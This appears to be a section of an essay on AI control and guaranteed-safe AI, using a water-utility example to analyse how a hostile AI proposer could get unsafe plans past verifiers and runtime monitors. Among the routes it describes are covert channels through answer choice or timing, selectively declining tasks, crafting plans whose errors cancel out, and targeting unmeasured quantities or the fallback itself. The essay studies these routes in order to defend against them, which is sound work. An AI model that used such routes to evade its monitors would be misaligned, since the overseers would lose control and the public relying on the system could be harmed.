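A proposer that has trained against the checking model may know exactly which unsafe plans would pass. It can do harm only if it is free to submit one of those plans and nothing stops the plan in time (premise 4 of the argument for failure). The company can therefore limit which plans the proposer can choose, or monitor each plan as it runs and step in if needed.

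### When only one answer can pass

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the strictest limit on choice. The verifier would require proof that the proposed solution is correct and that no other solution is. The proposer could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information, so it couldn't hide a message by choosing among equally good designs. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the choice, which measures how much information it can carry.

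Suppose the water company decides to pump for just one hour between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and asks the proposer to choose the hour. In the original checking model, which includes no leaks, pumping in any of the first eight hours keeps the fire reserve, while waiting for the ninth lets the tank fall to 180 cubic metres. The choice among the eight passing answers carries three bits of information. If the proposer could pick the starting minute, 451 answers would pass, and the choice would carry nearly nine bits. Requiring the pump to run in the earliest hour that passes leaves only one answer.

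A limit of k bits allows at most 2^k solutions. If each has a probability ε of being a false approval, the earlier limit of Nε on the chance of finding one among N plans becomes

2^k · ε.

For ε = 0.0001, this gives the following risks.

| Bits of choice (k) | Permitted solutions | Highest risk per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10% |

The weaker version works only if it limits the number of solutions on every task. A limit on the average amount of information is not enough. Suppose the proposer submits a standard schedule on 999 nights out of 1,000 and chooses freely among 1,024 schedules on the other night. Its choices then carry only about 0.02 bits a night on average, but the risk on that one night can still be 10 per cent.

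Limiting the choice also can't help when all the permitted answers share an error. With the cracked main and heavy demand, the tank ends the night at 105 cubic metres whichever hour the pump runs. Allowing only one answer is more useful when only some of the answers are dangerous. If starting the pump at 3 a.m. would burst an old main, a proposer with eight permitted answers could pick that hour, but the earliest-hour rule would prevent it.

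The proposer may have other ways to send a message. A commenter on Ammann's post points out that the proposer could vary how quickly it answers or how much energy it uses. The company could prevent the timing from carrying a message by releasing every answer at a fixed time. Single bits also add up, and a thousand one-bit answers could spell out about 200 letters. The commenter therefore takes the proposal to mean that people can use the system only N times, where N is the number of hostile bits a person can safely receive, but admits that nobody knows a good value for N.

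### A proposer that declines to answer

Even when a proposer can't choose its answer to a task, it can still choose which tasks to answer. Suppose the company sets 10,000 tasks, each with one permitted solution, and one of those solutions is unsafe but passes the check. A proposer that recognises it could answer that task and decline the other 9,999. The only answer the company received would then be unsafe, even though the failure rate would still be one in 10,000 tasks.

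A proposer that declined nearly every task would seem useless, and the company would probably replace it. It could instead answer 99 sound tasks for each one that leads to a false approval. One answer in 100 would then be a false approval, a hundred times the original rate. The company can limit this by requiring the proposer to answer a minimum share of tasks. If that share is half, false approvals make up at most 2ε, or 0.02 per cent, of its answers in the long run.

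But such a rule also binds an honest proposer. If the only permitted answer is unsafe because of the leak, the proposer can warn the company only by declining, and it can't explain why. A minimum share of answers may force it to submit the plan anyway. The company could let it send reports through a separate channel, but that would restore the freedom to send messages, which uniqueness was supposed to remove.

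### Which tasks have a single solution

Many mathematical tasks have exactly one solution. A whole number has only one set of prime factors, and a program can sort them so that the proposer can't choose their order. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a program can ever exceed its memory limit, also has one correct answer. There may be many proofs of that answer, but only the proof checker has to read the proof, so the company can delete it afterwards and pass on just the verdict.

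A planning problem can come close to having one solution if the company asks for the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery route, and adds a rule for breaking ties. This makes the proof harder, because somebody has to rule out all the other plans.

Most problems in engineering and science have many good solutions. A bridge can be designed well in many ways, and many programs do the same job. Asking for the shortest program would limit the proposer's choices in principle, but no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given output. Requiring a unique answer therefore suits narrow decisions within a larger job, such as when to run the pump, better than it suits designing a new water network, where a superhuman proposer would have most to offer.

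### Comparing predictions with observations

If the proposer must keep many options, the company can still stop a bad plan after it starts. The runtime monitor checks whether each observation is within the range the checking model predicted, and switches to the fallback if it isn't.

If the seven-hour stop falls on a night with heavy demand and the leak, the gauge reads 445 cubic metres at eleven o'clock, below the 460 to 480 that the model predicts. The fallback then switches on the pump, which adds 100 cubic metres an hour while the tank loses 55, so the reserve is never in danger. The leak may stay hidden for longer if the town draws less water at first, but even if heavy demand begins only in the seventh hour, the tank still holds at least 205 cubic metres when the monitor detects the excess loss. Hourly readings are therefore enough to make this false approval harmless.

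Errors take longer to detect when the model gives odds, because a single surprising result proves little. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a series of bets against the model. A gambler starts with one pound and stakes everything at each step, but may only place bets that don't gain money on average under any odds the model allows. If the model is right, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, for the same reason as the investor in the earlier argument about share prices. An alarm set at 20 pounds therefore has at most that chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the monitor runs.

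In their example, an agent moves along a row of cells and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The model allows an intended move to succeed between 65 and 85 per cent of the time, but a wind that the model omits raises this to 95 per cent for moves to the right. One permitted bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. Even at the model's highest success rate, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. With the wind, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by about 0.045 a step, and the money reaches 20 pounds after about

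ln 20 / 0.045 ≈ 67 steps.

With one reading an hour, 67 steps would take nearly three days, and the company has seven hours.

A monitor can also never detect a large error. The wind lowers the success rate of moves to the left to 55 per cent. If the agent moves left and right equally often, slips are more common than predicted to the left and rarer than predicted to the right, but they still make up 25 per cent of all moves, which matches the model's central estimate. A monitor that only tracks the probability the model assigned to each outcome therefore finds no evidence against the model. A proposer that knew about the wind and the monitor could choose a plan whose errors cancel out like this.

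Kurečka and colleagues tested their own design and two earlier kinds on 925 combinations of environment, model and error. They counted only simulated runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true odds raised an alarm. Their general-purpose design missed 5.0 per cent of these runs, and the earlier ones missed 15.8 and 21.5 per cent, although the runs were up to 10,000 steps long. Nobody had chosen the errors to escape detection, so a hostile proposer would probably escape it more often. The 5 per cent guarantee limits false alarms, not the missed errors that would leave the town without water.

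### Keeping the system recoverable

Ammann replies to Andrew Dickson's objection about short guarantees that a short period may be enough if the verifier proves that a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next few steps. The verifier then doesn't have to prove that the proposer's whole plan is safe. She bases this on the black-box simplex architecture.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a safety architecture for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under computer control, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. An advanced controller, which here would be the proposer, suggests one command. A baseline controller adds commands that lead to a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module then checks the whole sequence against a model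 of the machine. If the sequence passes, the machine carries out the first command and stores the rest as a backup. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the backup it stored earlier.

The machine starts with a safe backup and replaces it only with one that has passed the check, so it always has a safe backup. Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem therefore holds whatever the two controllers suggest, even if both are faulty. Older simplex designs needed a baseline controller that engineers had proved safe in advance.

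At the water company, the proposer would ask every hour to leave the pump off for one more, and the backup would be to switch the pump on and leave it on. In the model, an hour without pumping uses at most 40 cubic metres and a running pump more than keeps up with demand, so the check can allow another hour whenever the gauge reads at least 240. With the leak and heavy demand, the hourly readings are 500, 445, 390, 335, 280 and 225, so the check allows five hours and refuses a sixth.

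The model still omits the leak, but the company measures the tank again every hour, so the error builds up for only one hour. If the gauge read 240 cubic metres, another hour would leave 185, which is 15 short. An extra margin of 15 would cover this leak, whereas a check of the full seven-hour plan would need a margin of 105.

Mehmood and colleagues tested their design on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The baseline controller was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks, which they adapted from a system designed for two aircraft.

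| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | below the required distance | 1,500.5 feet |

The required distance was 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but forced them to take long detours, while the new design let them fly much closer to their intended paths. In another test, twelve simulated robots crossed a circle without colliding, and the decision module rejected the proposed commands ten times.

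These results show that the design can cope with bad controllers, but they are little evidence that it can cope with bad models, because the decision module used the same simulated physics as the aircraft it was protecting. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes an accurate model and argues that traditional control theory does too. A decision module can allow for limited disturbances by computing every state the machine could reach. For seven robots this took about two milliseconds, which is fast enough for routine use, but someone still has to set limits that the real disturbances will stay within. The safety theorem therefore depends on a sound model, just as the guarantee for a whole plan does.

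### What monitoring misses

Some harm happens before any deviation is visible. A badly timed pump start can burst a main within seconds, before the gauge shows anything unusual. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, stresses that detection alone can't prevent harm, because the system must also respond in time. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), backup methods need a state from which the system can recover and a controller that can recover it, and their guarantee doesn't cover sudden changes beyond the assumed limits. For example, if a main broke at four in the morning and lost 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank could drop from 260 to 120 before the next hourly reading.

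Other harm affects only things that nobody measures. Suppose a schedule keeps the tank at the right level but leaves the water standing so long that its chlorine breaks down and bacteria grow. The gauge readings would match the model's predictions all night. A chlorine sensor would detect this problem, but a proposer that knows which quantities the company measures can look for plans that do harm only through the others.

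The fallback may also be unsafe, because, as *Physical AI* warns, one faulty sensor or model can undermine both the permission to act and the fallback. Suppose the fallback starts the pump at full speed, and the checking model omits the risk that this will burst a main. A proposer that knows about the risk could submit a plan that will trigger the alarm on a leaky night, so that the fallback bursts the main.

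Defenders have a good answer to this last problem, which is to make the fallback depend on fewer things. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. The backup system has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions, and it has fewer safety rules to satisfy. The water company could use a valve that lets water flow down from a hillside reservoir. That requires a full reservoir and a working valve, but no demand forecast or pump. Wang and colleagues similarly emphasise separate safeguards for when a planner and its world model share an error. They add that a protective system needs a backup and a rule for switching to it, as well as an alarm.

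A fallback that slows everything down is often easier to justify than one that does something new. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and makes the car slow down and stay in its lane if it finds a danger. But slowing down isn't always safe, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This limits how long an undetected error can do damage, but the error could still do a lot of damage in the first minute.

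The proof shows only that a plan is safe if the model is right, and a monitor can test that condition. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise treats safety conclusions as conditional on assumptions that the system must keep checking while it runs. A critic of Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection applies to anyone who claims an unconditional guarantee. A monitor can miss errors, so the guarantee remains conditional, but monitoring makes some false approvals survivable.

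### Checking facts before a plan starts

The company could list the facts that a plan depends on and check them before running it, rather than wait for the tank level to fall too fast. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner that works this way. The planner stores facts it has observed separately from a learned world model's guesses.

A language model first writes several candidate plans and lists what each requires, for instance that the microwave is open. For each unknown requirement, the world model estimates how likely it is to be true and how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is close to even odds or very uncertain, the planner goes and looks. Otherwise it discards candidates that conflict with the world model's guess. Before the planner commits to a plan, a verifier must confirm every requirement using only observed facts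 and what logically follows from them. A wrong guess can therefore make the planner discard a good plan, but can't by itself get a bad one approved.

If the verifier's rules are sound and the initial observations are correct, the committed plan is feasible with probability at least

1 − Σ ε(p),

where ε(p) is the chance that checking fact p gives a wrong result, and the sum covers every fact that the planner checked. With five facts and a 1 per cent chance of error for each, the plan is feasible with probability at least 95 per cent. The world model's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula.

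Qu tested the planner on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave. It completed 98.7 per cent, against 98.3 per cent for the best earlier system, a difference of about half a task. The effect of removing the verifier is more informative. When the planner committed to plans on the basis of the model's guesses, its failure rate rose from 2 to 9 per cent, and it had to replan six times instead of three. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the planner scored 58.62 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.75 for the best earlier system. (One part of the paper still describes this second test as planned, so its details are less certain.)

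The high success rate on household tasks also depended on learning from failure. The planner completed only 88 per cent of tasks at first, and reached about 98 per cent after three or four rounds of using its failures to correct the world model and sometimes the verifier's rules. Failures do no harm in a simulated kitchen, but the water company would want the check to work the first time.

This approach would work well for the company when a fact is missing. Before a seven-hour stop, a crew could measure the flow out of the tank for ten minutes late in the evening, when the town uses little water. An unusually high reading would suggest a leak. But a check can have side effects, as when the household planner has to open a container to look inside. Its result can also go out of date. The company would still need the monitor, because a main that was sound at nine o'clock may crack at midnight.

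The approach is weaker against a proposer that is trying to get a plan wrongly approved. In Qu's planner, the language model that writes the plans also lists what they require, so a hostile proposer could leave out the requirement that no main is leaking. The company would have to take the list from the checking model instead, but if that model doesn't include pressure surges, the list would give no one a reason to inspect the old main.
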